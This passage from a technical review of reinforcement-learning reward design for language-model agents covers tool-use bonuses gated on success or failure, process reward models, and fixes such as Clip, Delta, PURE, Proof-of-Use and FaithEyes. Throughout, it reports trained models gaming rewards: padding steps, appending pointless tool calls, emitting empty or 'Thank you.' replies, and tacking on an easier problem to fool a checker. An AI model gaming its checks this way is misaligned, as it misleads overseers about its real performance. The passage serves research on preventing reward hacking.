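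If the simple detector and the published checker led to equally little farming under the strict rules, those rules would be enough on their own. The relaxed rules would show the checker's own contribution, because a checker that prevents farming should keep the farming rate close to the exact rule's while the simple detector's rate climbs. If the published checker's rate also climbed, the agent would have found meaningless trajectories that the checker accepts.

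The researchers should repeat the comparison in Unlock-Medium or Sequence-Medium, because in a single room the agent may find the task reward before it learns to farm bonuses. They could also measure the false acceptance rate directly, using deliberately meaningless trajectories. Huang, Liu and colleagues did this for their reward models by reversing trajectories, cutting them short and reordering their parts. The models still gave high scores to many of the altered trajectories, none of which fulfilled the instruction. The researchers could run the same test on EAGER's checker without training the agent further.

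## Language-model agents: paying the bonus only on success, or only on failure

Developers who train language models as agents face the same problem as those who design bonuses for BabyAI. The model receives a question, writes reasoning, and may then call a tool, such as a search engine, a function that crops an image or an interpreter that runs code. The tool's output is added to the model's context, and the model repeats these steps until it gives a final answer. The task reward depends on that answer, so developers often add a bonus for using tools.

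Many developers control this bonus with an outcome gate, a condition that depends only on whether the final answer was right. It doesn't need a trained checker like EAGER's, because every answer is already compared with a known correct one during training. Most outcome gates grant the bonus only after a right answer. A few grant it only after a wrong one, which is similar to neutralisation, where only failed episodes keep their bonuses.

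### Why developers reward tool use

A model that earns reward only for right answers may never learn to use a tool well, because its first attempts are too clumsy to help. In *DeepEyes*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about high-resolution pictures in which the relevant object can be tiny. The model could zoom in by giving the coordinates of a region. Early in training, it rarely did so and often chose poor regions. Without a bonus for zooming, it soon stopped zooming altogether.

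Accuracy also doesn't show how a model reaches its answers. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes two versions of a search agent with the same accuracy. One searches and uses what it finds, while the other answers from memory. Only the first is likely to be right about facts it never memorised.

Some tasks need many tool calls. In *LEXIHORIZON*, Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) trained an agent with a search engine that is sensitive to wording. A sensible query can fail because the page uses a different name for the same person, so the agent has to keep rephrasing. A reward for the answer alone gives it little reason to do so.

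However, models trained without the bonus don't always avoid tools. When Verma trained a search agent on its answer score alone, the agent made more and more redundant searches without answering better. An extra search sometimes helps and rarely hurts, so the reward didn't discourage redundant ones.

### What an unconditional bonus does

Most of these projects train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close relative. For each question, the model makes a group of attempts, usually between 5 and 16. The algorithm then gives each attempt an advantage:

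A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If all the attempts at a question earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question and gets all of them wrong, but two of them used a tool and earned a bonus b. GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which are both b/2 here, so the advantage is +1 for the attempts that used the tool and −1 for the others. A bonus of 0.01 therefore pushes the model towards the tool as hard as a bonus of 1. A limit like ELLA's can still ensure that success earns more than failure, but it doesn't weaken this push on questions the model always gets wrong. Some variants of GRPO skip the division, so the size of the bonus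 does matter in those.

In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge which of two long answers is better, checking facts with search engines for Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature. The model earned a bonus for choosing suitable tools. When it received the bonus even after a wrong verdict, it searched excessively, both in training and in later tests.

With an unconditional bonus, Zheng and colleagues' model kept zooming at a minimal, constant level rather than making a flood of calls, probably because a single zoom earned the whole bonus. A model may therefore make one call just to earn a flat bonus, but many calls if each one can add to the total.

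### Granting the bonus only after a right answer

The gate in *DeepEyes* is a single factor in the reward:

R = R_acc + R_format + 1[R_acc > 0] · R_tool

R_acc rewards a correct answer and R_format penalises badly structured output. The factor 1[R_acc > 0] equals 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The model receives R_tool if it zoomed in at least once. The table gives accuracy on three sets of questions about high-resolution images, for the original model and versions trained in different ways.

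| Training | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
| Text reasoning only, no zoom | 88.5 | 75.4 | 60.8 |
| Zoom available, no bonus | 87.4 | 53.4 | 55.4 |
| Zoom, unconditional bonus | 87.4 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| Zoom, bonus only after a right answer | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 |

On the two HR-Bench sets, most of the gain over training without a bonus came from having any bonus. The gate added between 0.8 and 3 points. Differences in testing could account for a gap that size, since a later paper that averaged ten runs measured the same model at 84.3 on V*, almost six points lower than the original result. The model trained without zooming also matched the best version on the 4K images, and zooming clearly helped only on the 8K images.

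With the gate, the model zoomed in more often over the first 45 training steps, then less often and more accurately as it learned to look only where it needed to.

Hu and colleagues use almost the same formula:

R = R_EM + sign(R_EM) · λ · R_tool

R_EM is positive when the verdict is correct, which makes the sign function 1; otherwise the function is 0. With λ = 0.5, the gate stopped the excessive searching. Removing the tool bonus entirely made the model write shorter responses, avoid searching and judge less accurately. Doubling λ made no statistically significant difference.

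Their task also shows a limit of gating on outcomes. The model chooses between two answers, so a random guess is right half the time. A model that calls the right tool, ignores the result and guesses still earns an average bonus of 0.25, half of what it would earn without the gate. A guess is much less likely to be right when the questions have open-ended answers.

Nong and colleagues needed a bonus that encourages many calls, so they let it grow with the number of calls, N, up to a cap:

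R_effort = min(0.005N, 0.15) · R_acc

The bonus reaches its cap at 30 calls. A judge model grades each answer on a five-level scale from 0 to 1, and R_acc is 0.9 times the grade. For a fully correct answer, each call adds 0.0045 and 30 calls add 0.135. The bonus is multiplied by R_acc, so weaker answers get a smaller one. An answer graded 0.75 receives 0.675, and 30 calls raise that to 0.776, which is below the 0.9 for a fully correct answer with no calls. At every grade, the bonus is too small to raise the reward past that of the next grade. The reward also subtracts 0.05 for each piece of repeated content, which cancels the bonus from about 11 calls on a fully correct answer.

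The trained agent outperformed the model it started from on all three benchmarks, by up to 8.7 percentage points. But Nong and colleagues did not train a version without the gate, so we don't know how much the gate contributed. The agent made 54.9 calls per question on average, and the bonus can't directly explain the calls beyond the thirtieth. The same training with a different method of managing old search results led to only 29.5 calls per question.

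### A failed run and the gate that followed

Verma's gate came after a failure that cost more than a thousand training steps. The search agent was a model with 4 billion parameters, and its reward added five components:

R = F1 + w_g · grounding − w_c · cost − w_r · redundancy − w_a · invalid actions

F1 measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. It is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both. If the correct answer is "Marie Curie", the answer "Curie" scores 2/3. The grounding component rewards answers whose words appear in the retrieved passages. The other components penalise the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. The agent earned or lost each component whether or not its answer was right.

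At step 500, the agent gave exactly the right answer to about 26.8% of test questions. By step 1,000, its training score had reached about 0.50, but its accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. At step 1,302, the run collapsed, with the agent producing outputs so long that they were cut off. Verma doubled the maximum length in case truncation was the cause, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

In the log for step 1,000, this agent makes about one search per question and has 88% grounding, whereas Verma describes it as searching a lot to look diligent. An agent that searches once and copies words from the results collects the grounding bonus and avoids most of the penalties.

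Verma's remedy was to multiply the four behavioural components by a function of F1:

R = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · aux

Here aux is the weighted sum of the four components, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The table covers three values of F1. The last three columns compare the rewards of an agent that behaves well (aux = 0.4) and one that behaves badly (aux = −0.4). Both aux values are invented for illustration.

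| F1 | σ(F1) | Gate, F1 · σ(F1) | Plain sum, aux = 0.4 | Gated, aux = 0.4 | Gated, aux = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.311 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 1.40 | 1.29 | 0.71 |

Under the plain sum, an agent could earn 0.40 for tidy behaviour and a completely wrong answer. With the gate it earns nothing.

The sigmoid contributes little to the gate. It equals 0.5 at F1 = 0, so the bonus falls to zero there only because it is also multiplied by F1. GRPO compares the rewards of different attempts and never differentiates the reward, so it doesn't need the differentiability that Verma gives as a reason for a smooth gate. The practical advantage of a smooth gate is that partly correct answers earn part of the bonus, which gives the agent some reason to behave well before it can answer perfectly.

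The last column shows that when an answer is wrong, the gate removes the penalties too, so an agent that repeats a search ten times and then answers wrongly loses nothing. The penalties also have to stay fairly small, because if aux falls below about −1.37, a perfect answer earns less than zero and the agent does better by answering wrongly.

Verma then removed parts of the design one at a time. An agent trained on F1 alone collapsed, and Verma stopped that run at around step 600. An agent trained on the plain sum did not collapse this time, but it performed worse than the gated agent, and its performance declined. Verma concludes that having several different components prevents collapse, while the gate improves the quality of training. A gate fixed at a constant value did worst of these variants. Verma also tried rescaling every component to the same variance before adding them. This did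 worse too, because a correct answer then counted for no more than avoiding a repeated search.

These results come from single training runs of one agent. Two tests of the best version, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not resolved the discrepancy. Small differences between the variants could therefore be noise.

### Padding a correct trajectory

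A success-only gate checks whether the model used a tool and answered correctly, but not whether the tool contributed to the answer. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Images via Self-Calling Agent*, trained a model called SubagentVL that hands parts of a question to copies of itself. Each copy sees one cropped region of the image and replies in text. The reward was 0.8 for a correct answer and another 1.2 if the model had also called a copy.

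Early in training, the model found these calls difficult to write and mostly answered on its own. From about step 20, it collected the bonus anyway by finishing its answer and then appending calls. Yang and colleagues fixed this with a second condition:

R = R_acc + R_format + 1[R_acc > 0] · 1[tool before answer] · R_tool

The model now had to call the tool before giving its answer. This stopped the trick, but a pointless call before the answer still earns the bonus. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues let the model leave fields blank in its calls, such as the instruction or the region. The model soon settled on about one call per question, typically repeating the user's question with a crop of a single object. It scored 85.9 on V*, compared with 91.6 when it had to fill in every field.

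*FaithEyes* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that only about half of the correct answers from such models came with a crop showing what the question asked about. A bonus paid only on success is the same for the other half.

The gate even tolerates calls that do harm. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability q on its own and p when it uses a tool, and the bonus is b times the reward for a correct answer. Using the tool earns more on average whenever

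p(1 + b) > q

A call that makes no difference has p = q, so it always earns more. A harmful call also earns more if it loses less than b/(1 + b) of the right answers. The table applies this condition to the published settings, a calculation the papers do not include.

| Source | Largest bonus relative to a right answer (b) | Share of right answers tool use can cost and still earn more |
|---|---|---|
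| Nong and colleagues, 30 calls | 0.15 | 13% |
| Wang and colleagues, gated version | 0.2 | 17% |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.5 | 33% |
| Yang and colleagues | 1.5 | 60% |

With a bonus larger than the task reward, it is unsurprising that SubagentVL looked for an easy way to collect it.

The incentive to pad is strongest on easy questions. If every attempt in a group is correct, only the bonus separates their rewards, and GRPO scales that difference up, as it does when every attempt is wrong. For example, if half the attempts in an all-correct group make 10 calls and half make 30, their rewards differ by only 0.09 under Nong and colleagues' reward, but their advantages are −1 and +1. Zheng and colleagues reduced this problem by removing questions that the original model always answered correctly, although other questions will become easy as training proceeds.

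### Questions the model cannot answer

A model never receives a success-only bonus on questions it always gets wrong. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of this on a model that writes Python code to crop, rotate or otherwise process images. They compared two versions of a bonus, both based on how many of the model's calls ran properly and were useful. The model received one version regardless of its final answer, and the other only when the answer was correct.

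In the gated version, the tool-call failure rate spiked twice, reaching about 18%. The average number of calls then fell sharply towards zero and never recovered, so the model ended up answering without tools. In the other version, the failure rate stayed low and the model settled at about one call per question.

*FaithEyes* argues that on a hard question the model earns no bonus however well it uses the tool, so nothing discourages it from writing broken code. This accounts for the failed calls but doesn't by itself explain why the model abandons tools. The condition p(1 + b) > q suggests a possible reason, where p and q are the chances of a correct answer with and without the tool, and b is the bonus. With b = 0.2, the gated bonus stops favouring tool use once broken code and useless crops reduce the model's success rate to more than a sixth below what it would be without the tool. Under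 the ungated bonus, the condition for a useful call is p + b > q. If the model would succeed 30% of the time without the tool, the gated bonus favours the tool only if p is above 25%, while the ungated bonus favours it if p is above 10%.

Zheng and colleagues used a success-only gate without any such collapse, perhaps partly because of their training data. They removed questions that the original model always or never answered correctly. Wang and colleagues removed only those their model always answered correctly, so their data could include many questions on which it never earned the bonus. Another possible reason is that zooming by giving coordinates is easier than writing a working program. No experiment has separated these explanations.

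A designer can give bonuses only for successful attempts and still discourage broken tool calls by penalising them on every attempt. Nong and colleagues subtract 0.1 for an invalid tool call whether or not the answer is right, and their agent's rate of failed calls fell from 12.8% to 2.0%. Verma likewise recommends always applying rewards and penalties for valid format, safety and avoiding loops, and making only extras such as efficiency depend on success. For models that almost never succeed, Verma suggests first training on example solutions or easier questions, because these models would almost never receive a bonus that depends on success.

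Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, train in two stages instead of making the tool bonus depend on whether the answer is right. In the first stage, the model earns reward only for using tools correctly, for example by turning a rotated document upright or zooming in on a known object. In the second, it earns reward only for correct answers and valid formatting. When they combined both kinds of reward from the start, the model often fell back on reasoning in text. With separate stages, it used tools increasingly often during the second stage, even though tool use no longer earned a bonus. The first stage requires training data in which the right tool action is known, so Dong and colleagues had to leave out two of their chart datasets that lacked this information.

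### Granting the bonus only after a wrong answer

Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Plan Before Search*, made the opposite choice. Their agent answers questions that take several searches. It first writes a plan that divides the question into smaller ones, then reasons, searches and summarises for each of them in turn. Its reward is

R = R_ans + 1[R_ans = 0] · (λ_fmt R_fmt + λ_plan R_plan)

R_ans is the same F1 score that Verma used. The agent earns the extra reward components only when its answer shares no words with the correct one. This is meant to let the model learn from the answer reward without interference when an attempt is already partly or fully right.

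R_fmt is 1 if the output has all the required parts and reasoning comes directly before each search, 0.5 if only the first condition holds, and 0 otherwise. R_plan depends on an alignment score S, which is the average F1 between each smaller question and the reasoning written for it. R_plan is 1 if S is above 0.25 and equals S otherwise.

The threshold is there because the model farmed an earlier version that used S directly. It copied the text of its plan into its reasoning, which raised S without helping it answer. Training collapsed around step 90, and the score fell from 0.6 to 0.1. With the threshold, the model gained nothing by increasing the overlap beyond a quarter, and training remained stable.

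This collapse shows that a model can farm a bonus even when only failed attempts receive it. The gate may also have made the collapse worse. Once copying started to harm the answers, more attempts failed, so the bonus determined the outcome of more comparisons and rewarded copying more often. With a success-only gate, the model receives the bonus less often as failures become more common.

A failure-only bonus also needs a size limit like ELLA's, and that limit can be very low when the answer reward has many levels. If the correct answer is one word, a 19-word answer that contains it gets an F1 of 2/20, or 0.1. If λ_fmt and λ_plan total more than 0.1, the agent can earn more from a well-structured attempt with an entirely wrong answer than from that 19-word answer.

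Qian and colleagues found that removing the plan component lowered accuracy on questions needing several searches by 1.7 percentage points for one model and 2.5 for another. They ran ablations without the component or without its threshold, but did not test whether limiting the component to failures helped. Even with the bonus, direct training succeeded with only a few models. The others first had to learn from 4,500 example trajectories generated by a small model that had trained successfully.

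VeriGate, another training method, uses scores for individual steps only when every attempt in a group fails. In such a group, an answer reward alone gives every attempt an advantage of zero, so the step scores provide the only training signal. If any attempt is right, the step scores aren't used, so they can't make a failed attempt outrank a successful one in the same group.

### Choosing a condition

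The table shows where a bonus can influence GRPO's comparisons under each condition. "Decides alone" means the attempts differ only in their bonuses, so even a tiny bonus has its full effect.

| Condition for the bonus | Every attempt right | Some right, some wrong | Every attempt wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | decides alone | adds to every attempt that earns it | decides alone |
| Right answer | decides alone | separates the right attempts | no effect |
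| Wrong answer | no effect | separates the wrong attempts | decides alone |
| Whole group wrong | no effect | no effect | decides alone |

A bonus given only on success encourages the model to pad answers it can already get right. Padding wastes computation and can reduce accuracy somewhat, but the model still needs right answers to earn any reward. A bonus given only on failure encourages the model to imitate the form of good work on questions it can't answer. This risk is more serious because the model has no successes on those questions to correct it, and in *Plan Before Search* such imitation ended the run.

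A success-only bonus therefore suits a model that already answers a fair share of its training questions and has to learn when tools are worth using. A failure-only bonus suits a model that rarely succeeds, if the behaviour it rewards is hard to fake. As the model improves, the failure-only bonus applies less often and the success-only bonus more often.

Designers can estimate in advance how often each condition will apply. A model that answers a question correctly 5% of the time will fail every attempt in a group of 16 about 44% of the time, and every attempt in a group of 5 about 77% of the time. At a success rate of 30%, those figures fall to 0.3% and 17%. With large groups and moderately difficult questions, a bonus given only when the whole group fails would almost never apply, while a bonus given only for success would apply to at least one attempt in nearly every group.

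## Language-model agents: judging whether each step was meaningful

With an outcome gate, a useless tool call earns the same bonus as a useful one if the final answer is right. To tell them apart, developers need a checker for individual steps. In mathematical reasoning, this is usually a process reward model, which scores the latest step given the question and the partial solution. For agents that use tools, it is often a general language model instructed to judge whether a call helped.

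A language model can easily farm such a checker if the developer just adds up the scores. In EAGER, the instruction fixes the number of questions, and each question earns a bonus only once. But a language model can write any number of steps, and each extra step is another chance to earn a bonus.

### What a step score measures

A process reward model learns from solutions in which every step has a label. Human labels are expensive. The most widely used set has 800,000 labels but covers only 12,000 problems, according to *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025). In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) generated their labels automatically. They cut each solution off after a given step and had a language model finish it eight times. If any attempt reached the right answer, they labelled the step correct.

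This label shows whether the solution can still succeed, not whether the step contributed anything. A step like "Let's continue" leaves the chance of success unchanged, so it counts as correct if the earlier steps were sound. The test also lets some real mistakes pass. If the language model recovers from a mistake in 10% of attempts, at least one of eight attempts will succeed 57% of the time.

### Adding up the scores

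Gao and colleagues used these scores to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They gave it a reward of 5 for a right answer, plus a score of up to 1 for every step. Its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 24.9% to 11.2% after one pass through the training data, then fell further. When they rewarded only right answers, accuracy rose to 30.6%.

The model had learned to write many short steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one example it collected a total reward of 146, about 29 times the reward for a right answer. Even the step "nothing" scored 0.13, and any positive score rewards the model for adding another step. Six empty steps scored 0.9 each earn 5.4, more than a right answer does.

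Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, saw the same kind of failure with a larger model and a process reward model trained on human labels. When they added up the reward model's scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average over five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to around 30.

They describe three ways their models exploited the checker:

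- **Planning without solving.** The checker scored steps that laid out an approach higher than steps that carried it out, where mistakes can occur. Under summation, the model learned to write the plan and stop.
- **One enormous step.** In one variant, the researchers subtracted the average step score of other attempts from each step, which penalised solutions with more steps. The model put its whole solution into a single step.
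- **No steps at all.** The model replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or gave an empty response. The checker scores each step without seeing what comes next, so it could not tell that no solution would follow.

Cheng and colleagues also recorded a collapse in a run that combined step scores with known answers, after they doubled the weight of the step scores. At training step 361, long and highly repetitive solutions with correct final answers began to appear, and four training steps later accuracy dropped sharply. The answer verifier accepted these solutions because it checked only the answer, and the process reward model's training data had contained no such repetition. The researchers tried withholding the reward for a right answer from highly repetitive solutions, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed.

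### Averaging the scores

An obvious fix is to use the average score, so that extra steps don't automatically add to the total. Rahman and colleagues tried something close to this with a checker that writes out its reasoning, marks every step correct or incorrect, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. The reward was

R = 0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · y

where k of the n steps are correct, and y is 1 if the verdict is favourable and 0 otherwise.

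The model responded by breaking simple operations into many small steps, which Rahman and colleagues call step inflation. Between training steps 80 and 270, its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39, with simple additions split over several steps. If each version had one wrong step, the share of correct steps would rise from 18/19 to 38/39, and the reward would rise by about 0.01. Even a difference that small can determine which attempts GRPO reinforces.

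Another rule gave each step a reward of +1 or −1, divided by the number of steps. Under this rule, the model instead put its entire solution into one step, which the checker usually accepted.

The model could also farm the checker's verdict on the whole solution. When Rahman and colleagues did not restrict the solution format, the model attempted the problem and then appended a different one that it could solve. The checker judged the appended problem and gave full reward, while accuracy on real tests fell almost to zero. The researchers stopped this by requiring exactly one answer with nothing after it.

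### Changing the arithmetic

Gao and colleagues propose two ways to stop extra steps from adding up. Clip subtracts a threshold η (eta) from each score and removes anything positive:

r′_k = min(r_k − η, 0)

Good steps then earn nothing and poor ones lose something, so a longer solution can never gain. Delta instead gives each step the difference between its own score and the next one:

r′_k = r_k − r_{k+1}

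The last step earns no process reward because the reward for a right answer already covers it, and the step before it keeps its full score.

Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, uses the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's score as its return, and later steps receive zero. To do this without rewriting the learning algorithm, they multiply each score by a weight that is much larger for low scores:

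r*_k = r_k · exp(−r_k/T) / Σ exp(−r_j/T)

The sum in the denominator runs over all steps. As the temperature T approaches zero, all the weight goes to the worst step.

For example, a failed solution might have four steps scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.40, with a mistake in the third. The model could then insert ten filler steps, each scored 0.9, before the mistake. The table shows the total process reward under each rule, counting a step as correct if it scores above 0.5.

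| Rule | Without filler | With ten filler steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.55 | 11.55 |
| Share of steps judged correct | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Clip, η = 0.9 | −1.10 | −1.10 |
| Delta | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.30 |

When step scores are summed, the padded failure earns more than a correct four-step solution with every step scored 0.95, which would earn 8.80 (3.80 for the steps and 5 for the right answer). The filler earns nothing under the last three rules, and with a threshold of 0.95, Clip would even subtract 0.05 for each filler step. PURE's weighted version is slightly less strict than a true minimum, so at T = 0.1, the value used in the published experiments, the filler raises the result from 0.33 to 0.34.

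Delta works because the differences cancel, as in potential-based shaping with the negative of the score as the potential, leaving only the score of the first step. In potential-based shaping, the remainder depends only on where the agent starts, but here the model writes the first step and can try to make it score well, so Delta doesn't guarantee policy invariance. However, the first step can add at most 1, while a right answer earns 5.

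Delta also leaves some incentive to pad. Gao and colleagues prove that the return from any step but the last is that step's score plus the reward for a right answer. If a useful step would score 0.7 and a filler step 0.9, the filler gets 0.2 more credit. The model therefore gets a higher return by writing the filler, unless doing so lowers its chance of a right answer by more than four percentage points.

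The table gives accuracy on MATH for Gao and colleagues' small model.

| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Right answers only | 30.6% |
| Right answers + summed step scores, after one pass | 11.2% |
| Right answers + Clip | 30.3% |
| Right answers + Delta | 30.7% |
| Right answers + Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

Clip and Delta prevent the damage, but they improve on ignoring the process reward model by less than a point, which could be chance. The evidence across models is a little stronger. When the researchers sampled answers at random instead of always taking the most probable words, all six models they tested scored 0.4 to 1.8 points higher with Clip and Delta than without step scores.

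PURE's minimum allowed training without any known answers. The larger model averaged 49.3 across the five benchmarks this way, compared with 48.3 when it trained on known answers alone. But at step 270, the model began giving meaningless replies like "Thank you." The minimum may encourage this, because adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it. Cheng and colleagues saw such hacking in every run that relied only on the process reward model.

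They solved this by including known answers for a tenth of the problems, which kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3. Nearly all of that increase comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. The average on the other four was 46.0 with the known answers and 45.4 without them. The known answers clearly helped stability, but the evidence that they improved reasoning is weaker.

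### Checking that the agent used the evidence

None of these formulas measures whether a high-scoring step was useful. For a search step, that depends on whether the agent relied on what it found. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave a search agent several sources to choose from and trained it on rewards for format and correct answers alone. It made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that opens the pages. That doesn't prove it ignored the results. In a more direct test, they replaced the text of a search result with the word "content", and the agent carried on as though it had found the information.

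Proof-of-Use requires the agent to state after every tool call whether the results were helpful and, if so, to cite the passages that helped by their identifiers. Three rewards are based on these statements.

The citation reward is +1 for a valid statement and −1 for an invalid one, averaged over the steps. A statement is valid if the answer is "yes" and it cites passages that exist, or if the answer is "no" and it cites none. An agent can satisfy this rule by calling everything unhelpful, so the reward mainly makes the other checks possible.

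The evidence reward tests whether the agent's statement depends on the text. Let q be the probability the agent gives to "yes". If the agent said "yes", the training system replaces the cited passages with unrelated text and measures the new probability, q′. The reward is q − q′, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7, and a fall from 0.9 to 0.85 earns only 0.05. If the agent said "no", the system instead inserts an invented passage that looks relevant, and the reward is q′ − q. To limit computation, the main experiments test one step per attempt.

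For the final reward, a separate language model scores how well the cited passages support the answer. Early in training this score makes up most of the answer reward. As the agent's accuracy rises, the weight moves to whether the answer is correct:

R_answer = α · support + (1 − α) · correctness, with α = σ(κ(τ − c))

Here c is a running average of accuracy, τ is the accuracy at which the two parts count equally, and κ sets how quickly the weight shifts. The agent receives the average of the citation, evidence and answer rewards, or −1 if its output has the wrong format.

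The trained agent outscored the earlier one, which had the same tools, by 4.2 to 10.6 points on seven question-answering benchmarks graded by a language model. When Ma and colleagues added an irrelevant tool, the trained agent's score on a set of biomedical questions fell only from 45.6 to 43.9, while a version of the baseline fell from 38.9 to 31.8. Some of the trained agent's advantage may come from first learning from example trajectories written by GPT-5, but an agent trained only on those examples did far worse than both the trained agent and the earlier one.

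The evidence reward tests whether the agent's "yes" depends on the passages, but an agent could judge the passages correctly and then answer from memory. The support score doesn't rule this out, because a remembered answer can agree with the cited text. The test with invented passages also rewards the agent for judging plausible text helpful even when the text is false.

### Counting helpful tool calls

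FaithEyes, the image-reasoning system whose ungated bonus avoided the collapse in tool use, applies a simpler judgement to each call. Wang and colleagues have a judge look at the question and the image the tool produced, and decide whether the object or detail in question is visible. The bonus is

R_tool = 1 − (n_fail + n_unhelpful) / n_tool

where n_tool is the number of calls, n_fail the number that crash or return nothing, and n_unhelpful the number the judge rejects. An agent that makes three calls, of which one crashes and one shows the wrong part of the picture, gets a third of the bonus. A single good crop earns all of it, so extra calls bring no benefit. The average stayed at about one call per question even when the researchers raised the weight of the bonus.

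The judge doesn't see the agent's reasoning or code, so the agent can't get a useless crop accepted by explaining it persuasively. If the judge rejects an image, the system discards it and gives the agent only the reason for the rejection, and the agent can try again.

The judge is the same model as the agent, with a different prompt. To train it, Wang and colleagues labelled the tool calls in existing trajectories that had one or two calls. They labelled a single call as helpful, and when there were two, they labelled the first unhelpful and the second helpful. These labels are easy to produce but crude, since the first crop of an image can be useful and the second can be just a closer view.

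To measure the effect, they took correct answers that involved an image from a tool and calculated the share with at least one helpful image, as judged by a much larger model. The table shows this share for HR-Bench 8K and the average accuracy on V* and both HR-Bench sets.

| Version | Correct answers with a helpful image | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 53.1% | 79.4% |
| Verdict not shown to the agent | 15.7% | 77.8% |
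| Bonus not scaled by helpfulness | 9.8% | 78.1% |
| Neither | 4.6% | 76.1% |

Accuracy changed by about three points while the share of answers with a helpful image changed more than tenfold. A developer who tracked only accuracy would hardly have noticed that most tool calls were pointless.

A model that judges its own work could learn to approve everything, as Dash and colleagues found with self-verified checklists. FaithEyes shows little sign of this. When the researchers used the much larger model as the judge during training, the share rose only to 56.2%, and accuracy barely changed. The small size of the bonus, a fifth of the reward for a right answer, may help. Accuracy fell when the bonus was given more weight.

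### Credit up to the first mistake

Most step checkers have to score every step, including those that follow from an earlier mistake. *Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a language model as a teacher that only has to find the first error in a failed solution. It treats the steps before that error as valid and assigns blame for the failure to the rest.

The teacher first solves the problem itself. If its answer is wrong, Cliff doesn't use the teacher for that problem and falls back on the ordinary reward for right answers, because the teacher judges less accurately when it compares against a wrong solution. In a test on 100 student solutions, half of them correct, a teacher with 32 billion parameters judged 91 correctly when it had a right solution for comparison and 60 when it had a wrong one. With a right solution, it placed the first mistake an average of 3.3 sentences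 from where human experts did.

Cliff then changes GRPO's advantages. Let A⁺ be the usual advantage of a right attempt and A⁻ the usual advantage of a wrong one. In a wrong attempt, text before the first mistake gets λA⁺ and text from the mistake onwards gets A⁻. (This λ is unrelated to the bonus size in EAGER.) Cliff then subtracts a constant so that the average advantage over all the text is zero.

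For example, suppose one of four attempts is right, all are equally long, and each wrong one goes wrong halfway through. The advantages, calculated from the published formulas, are:

| Part of the text | Plain GRPO | Cliff, λ = 0 | Cliff, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right attempt | +1.73 | +1.52 | +0.87 |
| Wrong attempt, before the mistake | −0.58 | −0.22 | +0.87 |
| Wrong attempt, after the mistake | −0.58 | −0.79 | −1.44 |

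With λ = 1, a sentence before the mistake earns as much reward as one in a correct attempt, so the model can gain reward by padding the solution before it makes a mistake. In Han and colleagues' experiments, this setting increased the average length from 1,506 to 1,959 tokens (pieces of words) and reduced accuracy from 65.7% to 64.0%. They therefore use λ = 0, which reduces the penalty for a valid beginning without rewarding it. They also treat any attempt that exceeds the length limit as wrong from the start.

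Han and colleagues also trained models on the teacher's verdict alone, to separate the effect of finding the mistake from that of having a teacher. Across two student models and three teachers, Cliff scored 1.0 to 3.4 points higher than this version in mathematics and 0 to 1.2 points higher in coding. Cliff can't help with problems where every attempt fails, because it builds on GRPO's advantages.

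### Rules that can only penalise

Agents that write software may run hundreds of commands, and a single command often has no clear value. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) therefore judge longer stages of the work. The agent first explores the task and writes a plan. A language model then turns the plan into stages and writes formal conditions for them in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. After the agent finishes, the system assigns its commands to the stages and checks whether each stage achieved its goal.

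Ordinary code can check some conditions, but others need a language model's judgement, which the agent could exploit. For example, a condition might require repeated attempts to fix a fault and test the result. The agent could run the same test command several times without changing anything, and the model might count this as persistence. Wang and colleagues describe this risk and add symbolic rules that flag patterns such as consecutive repeats and commands that do nothing. These rules can reduce a reward but never increase it, so the agent cannot earn extra reward by exploiting them.

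The outcome reward α is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the stage reward β is 1 or −1 depending on whether the stage met its goal. An unflagged step receives

r = α + 0.5β after a success, or α + 0.2β after a failure

A flagged step receives −1 or r, whichever is lower. The table gives the reward in all eight situations:

| Outcome and stage | Step not flagged | Step flagged |
|---|---|---|
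| Success, stage goal met | 1.5 | −1 |
| Success, stage goal missed | 0.5 | −1 |
| Failure, stage goal met | −0.8 | −1 |
| Failure, stage goal missed | −1.2 | −1.2 |

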